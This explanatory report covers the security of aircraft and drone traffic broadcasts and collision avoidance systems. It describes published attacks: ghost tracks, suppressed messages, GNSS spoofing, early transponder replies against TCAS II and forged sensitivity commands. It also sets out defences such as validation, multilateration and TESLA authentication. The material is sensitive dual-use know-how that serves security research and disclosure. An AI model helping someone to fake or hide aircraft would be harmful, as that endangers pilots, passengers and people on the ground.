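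ADS-L devices can add a digital signature. The sender computes it with a private key stored in the device, and a receiver checks it with the matching public key. The signature and its timestamp take 544 bits, compared with 160 bits for the traffic report and its header, so EASA allows at most one signature every ten seconds to save radio capacity. An aircraft flying at 70 knots covers 360 metres in that time. Signatures also require a register linking each key to a real owner, which the specification does not cover.

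FLARM, a traffic-warning system made by a company of the same name, was first used in gliders and is now also used in light aircraft and some drones. Its devices exchange position, movement vector and identity, as the company explains in *More Openness for Airspace Safety*. The protocol that FLARM (2026) published includes encryption, but every device has to be able to read every other device's messages, so anyone who obtains the common keys can also forge messages. Outsiders reverse-engineered an earlier version and published its keys, and researchers then forged messages that a receiver could not distinguish from a real aircraft's.

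Remote ID is meant for people on the ground, who can often receive it on an ordinary phone. Most aircraft have no equipment to receive it. It could move closer to the aviation systems, because according to FLARM's *EASA publishes Version 2 of the ADS-L Standard*, drones may be able to send Remote ID over ADS-L from the next version of the standard.

| System | What it broadcasts | Who receives it | Does it authenticate the sender? |
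|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B | Identity, position, altitude, velocity, accuracy | Aircraft, air traffic control, many drones | No |
| ADS-L | Similar data, plus emergency status | European drone traffic services, nearby aircraft | Optional signature, at most every ten seconds |
| FLARM | Identity, position, movement vector | Gliders, light aircraft, some drones | Encrypted, but outsiders have published keys |
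| Remote ID | Drone's identity, position and velocity, and its operator's or take-off location | Phones and police receivers nearby | American rules do not require it |

### How false messages change the traffic picture

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi et al., 2026) lists ghost tracks, changed identities, flooding and the overpowering of genuine messages among the threats to ADS-B.

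The first is an invented aircraft, or ghost, which appears on the receiver as an ordinary new track. In *On secure UAV collision avoidance*, Ewert and Strang give the example of a property owner who broadcasts the positions of nonexistent drones so that real drones that accept the messages will fly around the property instead of over it.

An altered track shows a real aircraft in the wrong place or under another identity. If the genuine messages still get through, the receiver has two positions for one address, and the track may jump between them.

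An attacker can make a real aircraft disappear by suppressing its messages. Receivers discard messages that fail the parity check, so corrupting a few bits can be enough to remove a whole report. When the reports stop, tracking software typically extends the track for a few seconds using the last known velocity and then drops it.

In a flooding attack, the attacker sends more messages than the frequency or the receiver can handle. Real aircraft may then appear late or not at all, even though the attacker hasn't targeted their messages individually.

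Suppression can be hard to recognise because receivers miss many messages anyway. Rahman, Porricelli and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of e-Conspicuity and Conflict Detection and Resolution Services in GA-UAS Encounter*, describe a test in southern Italy in which a light aircraft flew around a hovering drone and recorded the FLARM messages it received. Nobody was interfering with the radio. About 83% of the messages arrived within a second of the one before, but 4% came after a gap of more than five seconds, long enough for the light aircraft, flying at up to 80 knots, to cover about 200 metres. Its pilot should have received the first warning 1.65 to 2.15 kilometres from the drone, but received it at 1.45 to 1.60 kilometres. The team thinks missed messages may explain the delay.

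### When an honest aircraft broadcasts a false position

ADS-B, ADS-L, FLARM and Remote ID normally get their positions from GNSS, so an aircraft whose GNSS receiver is spoofed broadcasts a false position in a genuine message.

Spoofing can affect ADS-B displays well beyond the area where it occurs. RNTF's *GPS NOTAMS Not Enough for Safety* (2026) reproduces an opinion piece by Jeremy Bennington, an executive at the test equipment company Spirent. He describes spoofed aircraft whose ADS-B positions appeared hundreds of miles from their true locations, outside the area covered by the official warning to pilots. Pilots there could see traffic that did not exist, while the same spoofed receiver made the real aircraft disappear from ADS-B displays at its true location.

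Barodzka (2026), in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*, cites an industry count of more than 122,000 flights affected by GPS interference in the first four months of 2025, or about 1,000 a day. He puts the daily figure for the year at over 1,500. These figures include jamming, which often leaves an aircraft with no position to broadcast, so they don't show how many aircraft broadcast false positions.

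A drone's own receiver matters just as much, because collision avoidance depends on relative position. If r is the true displacement from the drone to the other aircraft, eᵢ is the error in the other aircraft's position and eₒ is the error in the drone's, the software computes

r′ = r + eᵢ − eₒ

If two aircraft have the same position error, their computed relative position is still correct. If only the drone is spoofed, all the traffic around it appears to shift by the same amount in the opposite direction. If a single spoofer captures both the drone and another aircraft, their computed positions nearly coincide, and the software falsely detects an imminent collision.

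Traffic management can pass a false position to many drones at once. In U-space, the European system of airspace with digital services for drones, crewed aircraft that are not under air traffic control must make themselves electronically conspicuous. EASA's *Electronic Conspicuity in U-space without ATC*, published with the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL in May 2026, describes how service providers collect the conspicuity data and pass it to drone operators and to each other. The crewed aircraft's pilot has no information about the drones and no radio contact with their operators, so the operators must use the traffic information they receive to avoid a collision.

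A provider that discovers that a position is incorrect or misleading does not currently have to do anything about it, although EASA may change this. Drone operators should take "appropriate actions" and report the problem, but nobody has defined the procedures yet. The proposed data standards require a reported position to be accurate only to within half a nautical mile (926 metres) 95% of the time, and they set no minimum for position integrity. A false track could keep drones on the ground, because providers should not activate a flight if a crewed aircraft is crossing its route or has declared an emergency. EASA expects to drop the condition about crossing aircraft.

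### Checking a position by interrogation

ADS-B validation compares a broadcast position with an independent measurement. C-UAS Hub's *ADS-B Spoofing Detection Solution Announced*, a press release for a product from the avionics company uAvionix, quotes a requirement that ADS-B tracks pass this check before a detect and avoid system can manoeuvre automatically in response to them. Unvalidated tracks can still produce a caution for the pilot.

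An aircraft with an interrogator can use the other aircraft's transponder for the measurement. It sends a query and times the reply. If T is the total time and d is the transponder's known response delay, the range is

R = c·(T − d)/2

The software also computes the range from the two aircraft's reported positions and compares it with R. A ghost aircraft with no transponder fails this check because nothing replies. But the replies are also unencrypted, and Ghazanfari and colleagues list forged transponder signals among the threats to collision avoidance systems.

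The reply also includes an altitude, which the software compares with the one in the ADS-B message. This test is weaker than the range test because both altitudes come from the aircraft being checked. The range test uses the drone's own GPS position as well as the aircraft's reported position, so if the drone's GPS has been spoofed, aircraft reporting their true positions can fail validation. Many simultaneous failures may therefore point to a fault on the drone.

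### The New York flight tests

Sagetech Avionics' *Airborne Omni-Directional Surveillance*, a report to the FAA, describes the company's 2025 flight tests of a prototype of ACAS Xr, the member of the ACAS X family designed for helicopters and similar aircraft. Older collision avoidance systems need at least one directional antenna, which measures the direction a reply comes from. These antennas are often too large or heavy for a drone, and nearby parts of the airframe can interfere with them. Sagetech tested whether one omnidirectional antenna, which receives equally from all sides, would be enough. It mounted the antenna under a TigerShark drone flying from Griffiss International Airport in Rome, New York.

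The drone and a Cessna 172, which acted as the intruder, flew 36 encounters in March, all with unaltered ADS-B data, to see how validation worked under normal conditions. They flew another 36 in May and 64 in August, and in some of these the team added an offset to the Cessna's reported position or altitude. In May and August the drone also flew four encounters with a simulated intruder, a transponder on the ground that reported a false position.

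A position passed validation if its range was within 1,115 feet of the measured value and its altitude was within 100 feet. In one encounter in May, the system accepted the Cessna's position with an added error of 500 feet and rejected it with an error of 1,750 feet. Most of the other results also matched the limits.

Validation sometimes failed when the team had added no error, and in several other cases it succeeded when the error was beyond the limits. Sagetech could not say whether the system or the test data had caused the wrong acceptances. The final report supports the conclusion that validation usually worked, but it leaves the success rates to separate flight test reports.

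One possible cause is that the system checked each position twice, once in the radio equipment and once in the ACAS Xr software, and accepted it if either check passed. The recorded data often showed a position marked as valid after the radio equipment had rejected it. This rule makes the system less likely to reject a true position but more likely to accept a false one. Sagetech recommended finding out how the two checks differ and whether the rule is the right one.

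More worryingly, the system sometimes kept using ADS-B as the source for a track after validation failed. Sagetech suggests switching to the transponder replies when they are available. But with an omnidirectional antenna, those replies give the aircraft's range and altitude but not its direction, so the system could issue an instruction to climb or descend but not to turn.

Even perfect validation would leave a lot of room for error, because the 1,115-foot limit is more than twice the 500-foot horizontal distance that defines a near mid-air collision. A tighter limit would reject more legitimate aircraft, since ordinary GPS errors and timing delays also affect the comparison.

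Sagetech flew a light aircraft with the same equipment near Portland, Seattle and Los Angeles to test it in heavy traffic. The receiver had trouble passing all the ADS-B position messages to the ACAS Xr processor. Engineers made several improvements, but the problem came back as the traffic got denser. In Los Angeles, the main cause was a wrong threshold setting. The fault affected only aircraft beyond the range that ACAS Xr has to cover, but it shows how ordinary traffic can strain a receiver even when no one is trying to flood it.

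### Why range leaves direction unchecked

A range measurement places the other aircraft somewhere on a circle around the drone, if both are at the same height. Every point on that circle passes the range test. If the reported direction is wrong by an angle θ at range R, the position is wrong by

error = 2R·sin(θ/2)

At two nautical miles, a direction error of 30 degrees shifts the aircraft's apparent position by about 6,300 feet without changing its range.

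Repeating the range measurement does not always expose a false position. Suppose the drone is flying straight north and a real aircraft is approaching from the north-east. A false track that mirrors the aircraft's path, approaching from the north-west, would be at the same range at every moment, so it would pass every check. The ranges would stop matching once the drone turned, but a right turn to avoid the false aircraft would take the drone towards the real one.

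With one omnidirectional antenna, ACAS Xr calculates direction from the same ADS-B message that validation is supposed to check. Even a rough independent measurement of direction would catch large errors. A directional antenna accurate to within 10 degrees would limit the sideways error to about 2,100 feet at two nautical miles. Sagetech concluded that an omnidirectional antenna can work for systems like ACAS Xr, but recommended studying whether a measured bearing would have prevented the wrong acceptances.

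### Checking positions from the ground

Multilateration locates a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches several receivers on the ground. If receivers at sᵢ and sⱼ pick up the same message at times tᵢ and tⱼ, the transmitter's position x satisfies

c·(tᵢ − tⱼ) = |x − sᵢ| − |x − sⱼ|

This works like satellite positioning in reverse, with one transmitter and many receivers. Subtracting one arrival time from another cancels the unknown transmission time. Four receivers give three independent differences, which are generally enough to find a position in three dimensions.

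The method ignores the position in the message, so unlike a signature or a range check, it works against both forged messages and spoofed GPS. It locates the transmitter, so a ghost aircraft broadcast from a car park appears in the car park, and an aircraft with spoofed GPS appears at its actual position.

The main objection to multilateration is cost. The uAvionix press release calls older ways of validating ADS-B, including multilateration and radar, immensely expensive, although the company was promoting a cheaper alternative. Multilateration receivers need closely matched clocks, and if they get the time from GPS, jamming could affect them too. Several receivers must also pick up the same message, and hills and buildings block signals from low-flying aircraft. Covering airspace below 400 feet, where delivery drones fly, would therefore take many more receivers than covering airliners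 at cruising height.

Jansen and colleagues tried to detect false messages using the existing OpenSky Network, which collects ADS-B messages from more than 1,000 receivers, mostly run by volunteers. They looked at which receivers picked up each message rather than comparing arrival times. Messages from an aircraft over Frankfurt normally reach a certain set of receivers, so a message that gives a position over Frankfurt but reaches only one of them is suspicious.

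Researchers divided Europe into squares about 10 kilometres wide and trained a classifier on one day of traffic in February 2020, with nearly 133 million messages from 729 receivers. They assumed that this traffic included no attacks and created attacks by altering real flight data. When they simulated forged ADS-B messages, the system's trust score fell almost immediately. The system had more difficulty detecting attacks that reached several receivers but not all of them, especially where only a few receivers covered the area.

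GPS spoofing took much longer to detect because the false position starts out close to the true one. When the false track differed from the real one by 45 degrees, the system detected 99.5% of attacks within an hour, with a median delay of about six to nine minutes. When the difference was one degree, it detected between 65% and 77%, with a median delay of about 40 minutes. The team reported no false alarms, but only because it had set the alarm threshold just low enough to avoid any on the same 1,000 test flights, so new traffic could still trigger some.

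Traffic managers could use such a system to flag suspicious aircraft, but it is too slow and too coarse to prevent a collision. Shifting an aircraft's position within its 10-kilometre square would not change the reception pattern. Attackers can also add their own receivers to an open network and feed in false reports. The system needs at least three honest receivers covering the same airspace, and there may be fewer at low altitude.

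### Authenticating the broadcasts

With cryptography, a receiver could identify a message's sender without help from the ground. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is working on this for DroneCast, a system in which drones would broadcast their position and speed to each other about once a second. Ewert and Strang of DLR compare several ways to protect the messages.

DroneCast has to support at least 100 drones per square kilometre. With a range of one kilometre, each drone could hear more than 300 others, so messages must be short. The current design allows 484 bits, of which 256 are for security, 32 for detecting errors and 196 for everything else.

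A message authentication code, the kind of tag Galileo adds to its navigation data, is the most compact option. But checking the code requires the same secret key that created it, so every receiver of a broadcast would need the key, and anyone with the key can forge messages.

Digital signatures avoid this problem because the key that checks a signature cannot create one. But they take more computing power, and many are longer than 256 bits. DroneCast would have to split such a signature across several messages. If one part were lost, the receiver could not verify anything until the next complete signature arrived.

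Ewert and Strang recommend a third method, TESLA, the delayed-key scheme behind Galileo's authentication. Before take-off, the drone picks a random final key and works backwards, computing each earlier key from the one after it:

Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ)

H is a one-way function, so computing an earlier key from a later one is easy, but the reverse is practically impossible. Other drones need a trusted copy of the first key, K₀. In flight, the drone uses the next key in the chain for each message and reveals it about a second later. The receiver accepts the key only if applying H to it one or more times produces a key it already trusts. A forger who hears the key cannot use it to forge messages, because receivers reject new messages protected by a key that is already public. A receiver that misses a key can compute it from any later one.

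The keys for a two-hour flight take up only 113 kilobytes. In simulations with lost messages, the wait between verifiable messages increased sharply under signatures but was steadier under TESLA. TESLA requires a reasonably accurate clock so that the receiver can check whether a key was still secret when the message arrived. A drone that gets its time from satellites would therefore also depend on GNSS to verify messages.

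Ewert and Strang have not settled how drones would get each other's first keys. A drone near the edge of a country's airspace might meet others whose keys it has never received, and ignoring them could cause a collision. They propose giving each unverified sender a trust score based on simple rules. A sender loses trust if it reports impossible speeds, hovers in place for a long time, transmits irregularly or gives conflicting positions. If its equipment allows, the drone also compares the signal's strength and direction with the reported position. Penalties fade over time, and a successfully verified message clears them.

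These rules would catch crude forgeries, but an attacker could evade them by staying within the limits. The rules could also penalise legitimate drones. Delivery and inspection drones often hover, and in the Italian test, Rahman and colleagues found sharp false spikes in the speed and direction reported by a drone that was holding still. Ewert and Strang also considered learned anomaly detectors, but there is too little real DroneCast traffic to train them.

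Authenticating messages also does not protect against GPS spoofing, because a spoofed drone will still sign its false position. To counter this, the device that Rahman and colleagues tested used Galileo's authenticated signals to determine its own position. But the team used ordinary FLARM messages to detect conflicts because this was convenient during development, so the aircraft receiving them did not get that protection.

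Aircraft already in service are the largest obstacle to authenticating these messages. Researchers have proposed authenticated versions of ADS-B, but Jansen and colleagues point out that aviation equipment can take decades to develop and that changes to it need lengthy certification. EASA has ruled out upgrading certified ADS-B and Mode S transponders to ADS-L. As long as many aircraft keep their old equipment, a drone cannot safely ignore unsigned messages, so a forger can leave out the signature.

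ADS-L devices must accept software updates, which should make later improvements easier, but they must also stay compatible with older devices. When another aircraft is within one kilometre horizontally and 800 metres vertically, or less than 30 seconds from its closest approach, an ADS-L device must use a protocol version that the other aircraft can read. If a future version made authentication compulsory, a device would still have to go back to the older format near an aircraft that had not been updated.

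## What false traffic does to collision avoidance

A false track can push an aircraft off course only if the collision avoidance software accepts the track, classifies it as a threat and commands a manoeuvre. Airliners have carried such software since the 1990s, so most research on its security concerns airliners rather than drones. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews the software's two generations, TCAS II and the ACAS X family.

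### TCAS II and the ACAS X family

TCAS II gives pilots two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory helps them look for a nearby aircraft. A resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend, level off or hold their vertical speed, and they must follow it even if it contradicts an air traffic control instruction. Aviation authorities settled that rule after a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which one crew obeyed its advisory to descend while the other ignored an advisory to climb and descended on a controller's instruction. Under the same rule, a controller whose radar shows no traffic cannot overrule a false advisory.

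Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and respond. But TCAS's many hand-written rules are hard to change, and it produces more unnecessary alerts as traffic gets denser. The FAA therefore backed ACAS X, which uses score tables instead.

| System | Built for | How it finds traffic | Manoeuvres | Who flies them |
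|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Airliners and other large aircraft | Transponder replies, with ADS-B to reduce the number of queries | Climb or descend | Pilots, or the autopilot on some airliners |
| ACAS Xa | Airliners, to replace TCAS II | Transponder replies and validated ADS-B | Climb or descend | Pilots, or the autopilot on some airliners |
| ACAS Xu | Large unmanned aircraft | Transponder replies, validated ADS-B, radar or other sensors | Climb, descend or turn | Remote pilot or autopilot |
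| ACAS sXu | Small drones flying BVLOS | Mainly broadcasts, onboard sensors and tracks sent from the ground | Climb, descend or turn | Remote pilot or autopilot |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and similar unmanned aircraft | Transponder replies, ADS-B, onboard or ground radar | Climb, descend or turn | Pilot, remote pilot or autopilot |

On an unmanned aircraft, either a person or the autopilot responds, depending on the installation. The standard for ACAS sXu dates from late 2022, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE publishes industry position report on ACAS sXu standard*. ACAS Xr was still in development in January 2026, when NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reported that a developmental version had more than halved a simulated helicopter's risk of a near mid-air collision.

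### How an invented aircraft produces an advisory

Suppose an airliner with TCAS II is flying level at 8,000 feet and someone on the ground imitates another aircraft's transponder. TCAS detects the false transponder's broadcasts, interrogates it and builds a track from the replies. As long as plausible replies keep coming, the false aircraft stays on the display like a real one.

To judge danger, TCAS estimates tau, the time in seconds until the two aircraft are closest. Dividing range by closing speed would give a simple estimate, but it fails when aircraft drift together slowly. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 10 knots would appear to have three minutes left, even though a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. The software therefore uses a modified formula, which Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Realistic Attacks on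 Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, give as

tau = −(r − m²/r) / min(−6, ṙ)

Here r is the range in nautical miles, ṙ is its rate of change in knots (negative when the aircraft are closing), and m is a distance modifier. Multiplying by 3,600 converts the result from hours to seconds. Tau reaches zero at range m instead of at the moment of collision, and the −6 stops the formula from dividing by a closing speed below 6 knots.

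With m = 3 nautical miles and a closing speed of 200 knots:

at 5 nautical miles, tau = (5 − 9/5)/200 hours, or about 58 seconds

at 4 nautical miles, tau = (4 − 9/4)/200 hours, or about 32 seconds

The simple estimate would have been 90 and 72 seconds. Smith and colleagues use the 3-mile modifier to calculate when the system starts interrogating an aircraft directly, which it does once tau falls below 60 seconds. At this closing speed, this happens when the aircraft is about 5.1 nautical miles away.

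TCAS II uses smaller modifiers for the advisories themselves, and these vary with altitude. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) lists them. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, a traffic advisory requires a tau of 40 seconds or less with a modifier of 0.75 nautical miles, and a resolution advisory requires 25 seconds or less with a modifier of 0.55. An invented aircraft closing at 200 knots would therefore trigger the traffic advisory at about 2.5 nautical miles and the resolution advisory at about 1.6, provided that it also passed the altitude tests, which it can easily do by reporting an altitude close to the airliner's.

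TCAS then projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then selects the gentlest advisory in that direction that provides enough separation. If the invented aircraft reports an altitude slightly above the airliner's, TCAS will normally instruct the airliner to descend.

ACAS X reaches its decision by a different route. Its vertical logic describes an encounter by the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. For each such state s and each possible advisory a, engineers compute a score Q in advance, working backwards from the moment of collision:

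Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R contains a large penalty for a collision and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. P is the probability that state s leads to state s′ in the next step, which allows for slow pilots and unexpected moves by the other aircraft. The maximum is over the advisories a′ available in that next step. In flight, the system does not know the exact state, so it gives each possible state a probability b(s) and chooses the advisory with the highest value of

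Σ b(s) · Q(s, a)

These probabilities make ACAS X better than TCAS at handling noisy measurements. They do not help much against a fake aircraft whose reports are smooth and consistent, because b(s) only covers where the aircraft could be and leaves out the possibility that it doesn't exist.

Aircraft can also get false advisories without an attacker. Ghazanfari and colleagues cite FAA guidance warning that both TCAS II and ACAS Xa sometimes track their own aircraft and treat it as a threat.

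### How a hidden aircraft removes one

The opposite failure occurs when an aircraft's messages do not get through. Once the software drops the aircraft's track, it stops running the threat logic for that aircraft, so neither pilots nor flight software get an advisory, and the display looks the same as it would if the aircraft were not there.

If the other aircraft still receives signals normally, its own collision avoidance system may resolve the conflict. This is less likely when the conflict involves a drone, because most drones do not transmit ADS-B and many light aircraft have no collision avoidance system.

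The two failures could be more dangerous together. *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities* (Berges, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2020) analyses a case in which an attacker hides a real aircraft and invents another, so that the manoeuvre away from the invented aircraft leads towards the real one. The researchers tested their software only on simplified emulators, not a real TCAS unit, and lost nearly 60% of the packets even in the best run. The attack is logically sound, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone could carry it out in flight.

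A false track can also interfere with the response to a real aircraft that the system sees perfectly well. When ACAS X faces several intruders, it scores each advisory against each one separately, takes the worst of these scores, and chooses the advisory whose worst score is highest:

chosen advisory = the a that maximises minᵢ Qᵢ(a)

Choosing a manoeuvre by weighing all intruders together makes sense when they are all real, but a false aircraft influences the choice as much as a real one and can rule out the best escape. Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with two intruders equally far away on opposite sides. Turning left looks as bad as turning right, so the logic selects no manoeuvre. If one of the intruders were false, the system would have passed up a safe turn.

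Yu and colleagues describe a related problem in which TCAS resolves two conflicts independently and sends an aircraft from one pair towards an aircraft from the other. They suggest that an attacker could cause this among drones by tampering with traffic data.

### Why range measurement limits an attacker

An attacker can choose the altitude in a transponder reply but has much less control over the range, which the victim works out for itself from the reply time, as in ADS-B validation. If the attacker waits for each query and replies with the normal delay, the invented aircraft appears exactly as far away as the attacker's transmitter. It seems to approach only when the victim flies towards the transmitter, and it cannot appear closer than the transmitter really is. (The paper by Smith and colleagues misprints the range formula, dividing by the speed of light instead of multiplying, and in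 one place gives the 6 in the tau formula in nautical miles per second instead of knots.)

This geometry limits the altitude at which airliners are easy targets. In the attacker's worst case, the transmitter must be within 3.1 nautical miles, or about 18,800 feet, for the victim to interrogate it directly. Smith and colleagues wanted the horizontal part of that distance to be at least as large as the vertical part, so that the aircraft would stay in range long enough. The two parts are equal at 13,306 feet, which is therefore the upper limit. Their lower limit was 2,350 feet, the nominal minimum height at which collision avoidance is available.

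They then tested the idea in simulation by running the official ACAS X code on 6,000 real flight paths, 1,000 from each of six airports in Europe and the United States. The simulated attacker stayed at a fixed point on the ground. For each flight, an optimiser tried different altitudes and climb rates for the fake aircraft and two positions for the attacker, and kept the most disruptive combination.

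The attacks produced a resolution advisory on 2,640 flights, or 44%. The share was 79% among flights that started and ended within the vulnerable altitudes. The average deviation was about 590 feet, and the longest continuous advisory typically lasted 25 seconds. Descending aircraft were the most vulnerable, with advisories on 68% of flights, compared with 30% for climbing aircraft and 20% for level ones. The share of flights with an advisory was 63% at Heathrow and 19% at Washington Dulles, where far fewer of the recorded flights were at vulnerable altitudes.

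Smith and colleagues at one point describe the 44% as the success rate of random attacks, but each result is the best attack the optimiser found for a flight path it already knew. A real attacker would have to predict the path. The simulation also assumed that the replies would always get through and that pilots would respond at once. On the other hand, it did not allow the attacker to manipulate range, which later research showed is possible.

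### The laboratory attack on TCAS II

A standard Mode S transponder waits 128 microseconds before it replies, and TCAS subtracts this delay when it calculates range. An attacker who replies sooner therefore appears closer. Several teams tried to exploit this but failed because their equipment could not receive and answer a query fast enough. Longo and colleagues succeeded in 2024 against a certified TCAS II unit, with its antennas inside a shielded enclosure.

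Their system could reply up to 28 microseconds early, enough to make a transmitter 4.2 kilometres away appear to be at zero range. They could move a false aircraft along a chosen path with a median distance error of about 125 metres, and the TCAS unit responded with traffic advisories and then resolution advisories. When they placed a stationary false aircraft just inside the threshold, the resolution advisory took up to 20 seconds to appear. An airliner at cruising speed covers 4.2 kilometres in about 16 seconds, and the team estimated that an attack had about an 80% chance of succeeding in that time.

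The attacker could not control the direction in which the false aircraft appeared, because TCAS measures where the signal comes from. This does not protect TCAS II, which only orders climbs and descents. It may matter more for ACAS Xu, sXu and Xr, whose horizontal logic uses the intruder's direction to choose between left and right turns. An attacker who could not change that direction would have less control over which way the drone turned.

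Longo and colleagues also found a way to switch off resolution advisories. TCAS II accepts commands from ground stations to reduce its sensitivity, a feature meant to prevent unnecessary advisories when aircraft are landing on parallel runways. The unit does not check who sent the command. In the tests, a forged command immediately limited the unit to traffic advisories. The change lasts a few minutes unless the attacker repeats the command.

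No other traffic was using the frequency inside the enclosure. Outdoors, an attacker would need a powerful transmitter, a receiver that could pick out the victim's queries from all the others, and an accurate estimate of the victim's position. These requirements apply mainly to faking an aircraft, since switching off advisories takes much less precision.

In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published both vulnerabilities. CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025) says operators can fix the forged sensitivity command, CVE-2024-11166, by moving to ACAS X or upgrading the transponder to the newer DO-181F standard. There is no fix for the invented aircraft, CVE-2024-9310. CISA judged both unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory.

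### The false alerts at Reagan airport

Less than six weeks later, on March 1, 2025, aircraft approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received resolution advisories about traffic that nobody could see. The alerts continued for about three hours. The area normally has fewer than three such advisories a month, according to *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, Hoag and Sirigu's analysis for the satellite tracking company Aireon.

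The official explanation is that the government was using counter-drone equipment nearby. At a Senate hearing on March 27, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Navy and the Secret Service had been testing the equipment on the frequency band used by TCAS, although the FAA had warned them not to. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

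A letter sent on April 14 by two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) gives the most detailed public account of the FAA's findings. According to the letter, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the system on the condition that its frequencies were limited and filtering was used, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those terms and without giving notice. The letter reports ten resolution advisories and three abandoned landings. *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, 2026), a Reuters report from February 2026, still gave the same explanation.

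That account identifies a source but does not explain how it produced the phantom. The data collected for *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) show one consistent false aircraft, whereas ordinary interference would be expected to block or corrupt replies. TCAS broadcasts details of the threat whenever it issues a resolution advisory, and eight aircraft sent 110 such messages. Nearly all of them gave the intruder's altitude as 2,300 feet on the standard pressure scale, and all classified its transponder as Mode C, an older type that reports altitude but not identity. Pilots saw no intruder, and controllers had no radar return from one.

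The messages also included the phantom's range. Circles drawn around the aircraft at those ranges did not cross at one point, as they would have if the phantom had been a fixed transmitter replying normally. Either the phantom was moving along with each aircraft in turn, which is hard to believe because nobody saw it in good visibility, or it was a fixed transmitter that appeared closer than it was. Longo and colleagues consider a ground transmitter more likely and estimate that it was close to P-56B, a small restricted airspace zone in Washington. In a laboratory, they made a transmitter appear 1.9 kilometres closer by imitating a Mode C transponder.

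The paper presents the incident as evidence that someone had already attacked TCAS in flight. Its data support a transmitter that imitated an aircraft but do not establish intent, and Longo and colleagues acknowledge that locating a source does not identify who was responsible. They also point out that a counter-drone system could inject false traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected area. The FAA's explanation is the best supported, since it rests on direct measurements of the radio spectrum. Either way, the incident weakens CISA's assurance that such attacks are unlikely outside a laboratory, because false traffic triggered real advisories on aircraft carrying passengers.

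### What changes when the aircraft is a drone

Many small drones have no interrogator, so they cannot check a broadcast position by measuring range. An attacker could make a false aircraft appear at any range and direction just by broadcasting that position, without the early replies that made the TCAS attack so difficult. A larger drone with ACAS Xu or Xr can interrogate transponders and validate ADS-B positions. This again limits the ranges an attacker can fake, but it can leave direction unchecked, as the New York flight tests showed.

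The altitude limits from the 2020 simulation do not protect low-flying drones. The lower limit of 2,350 feet reflects when airliners' collision avoidance systems are available, and the attack's geometry still works below it. A delivery drone at 400 feet can pass within 400 feet of a transmitter on the ground, so even an attacker who could not manipulate range could make a fake aircraft appear very close.

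A drone may also respond without anyone questioning the advisory. Smith and colleagues cite a simulator study of 30 pilots in which crews who thought TCAS was malfunctioning tended to reduce its sensitivity or switch it to standby. This stopped the false advisories but removed protection from real traffic. An autopilot would keep following false advisories unless engineers had written a rule for this case, and a remote pilot can't look out of a window to check whether the traffic is real.

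The same manoeuvre can also have different consequences for an airliner and a drone. An airliner that descends 590 feet from 8,000 feet disrupts the traffic below it, but a drone at 400 feet would hit the ground before completing that descent. Amazon's test in Oregon showed that even a much smaller avoidance descent can end in a crash. ACAS X can penalise descents at low altitude, which favours climbing or turning. But a 590-foot climb from 400 feet would take the drone to nearly 1,000 feet, where it is more likely to meet crewed aircraft.

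These are inferences from how the systems work. Smith and colleagues simulated airliner flights, and Longo and colleagues tested TCAS II, so their 44% and 80% figures don't apply to drones. Neither study measured how often false traffic would make an Xu, sXu or Xr system manoeuvre, how far the drone would move, or how often it would end up closer to a real aircraft or the ground.

### Radar as a second source

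Radar relies on echoes, so it can detect an aircraft that broadcasts nothing and gets no return from one that does not exist. Sagetech Avionics' *Hybrid Onboard and Ground-Based Sensor Integration of ACAS Xr DAA* describes 2025 flight tests in North Dakota that connected two ground radars and one onboard radar to a prototype of ACAS Xr. The team flew 270 encounters against light aircraft, using two drones for the first 146 and a Cessna equipped to behave like a drone for the rest. In some encounters, the team blocked or switched off the intruder's broadcasts and transponder replies to see whether radar could replace them.

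| Radar | Tracking | Delay before ACAS Xr received the data |
|---|---|---|
| DeTect, on the ground | Followed the intruder about 75% of the time on average, against a required 95% | Typically more than 3 seconds |
| Vantis network, on the ground | Met the 95% requirement in 6 of 34 runs | About 0.5 to 0.7 seconds on average |
| EchoFlight, on the aircraft | Many false and duplicate tracks, typically not useful for avoidance | Not reported |

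Sagetech concluded that radar was usually good enough for ACAS Xr to give meaningful traffic information and advisories when the intruder's broadcasts were missing. In one run, a radar track filled a short gap in the ADS-B data. This is encouraging for the hidden-aircraft case, but delays matter. The draft standard allows the whole system 2.3 seconds from receiving sensor data to issuing a warning. At a closing speed of 200 knots, a three-second delay makes the software's estimate of the intruder's position wrong by about 1,000 feet.

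Some of the advisories were confusing. As the intruder came close, the system often reversed the direction of the turn it had ordered. It sometimes kept telling the drone to hold its heading long after the other aircraft had passed. Sagetech says a newer version of ACAS Xr fixes some of the problems it found, but recommends further tests.

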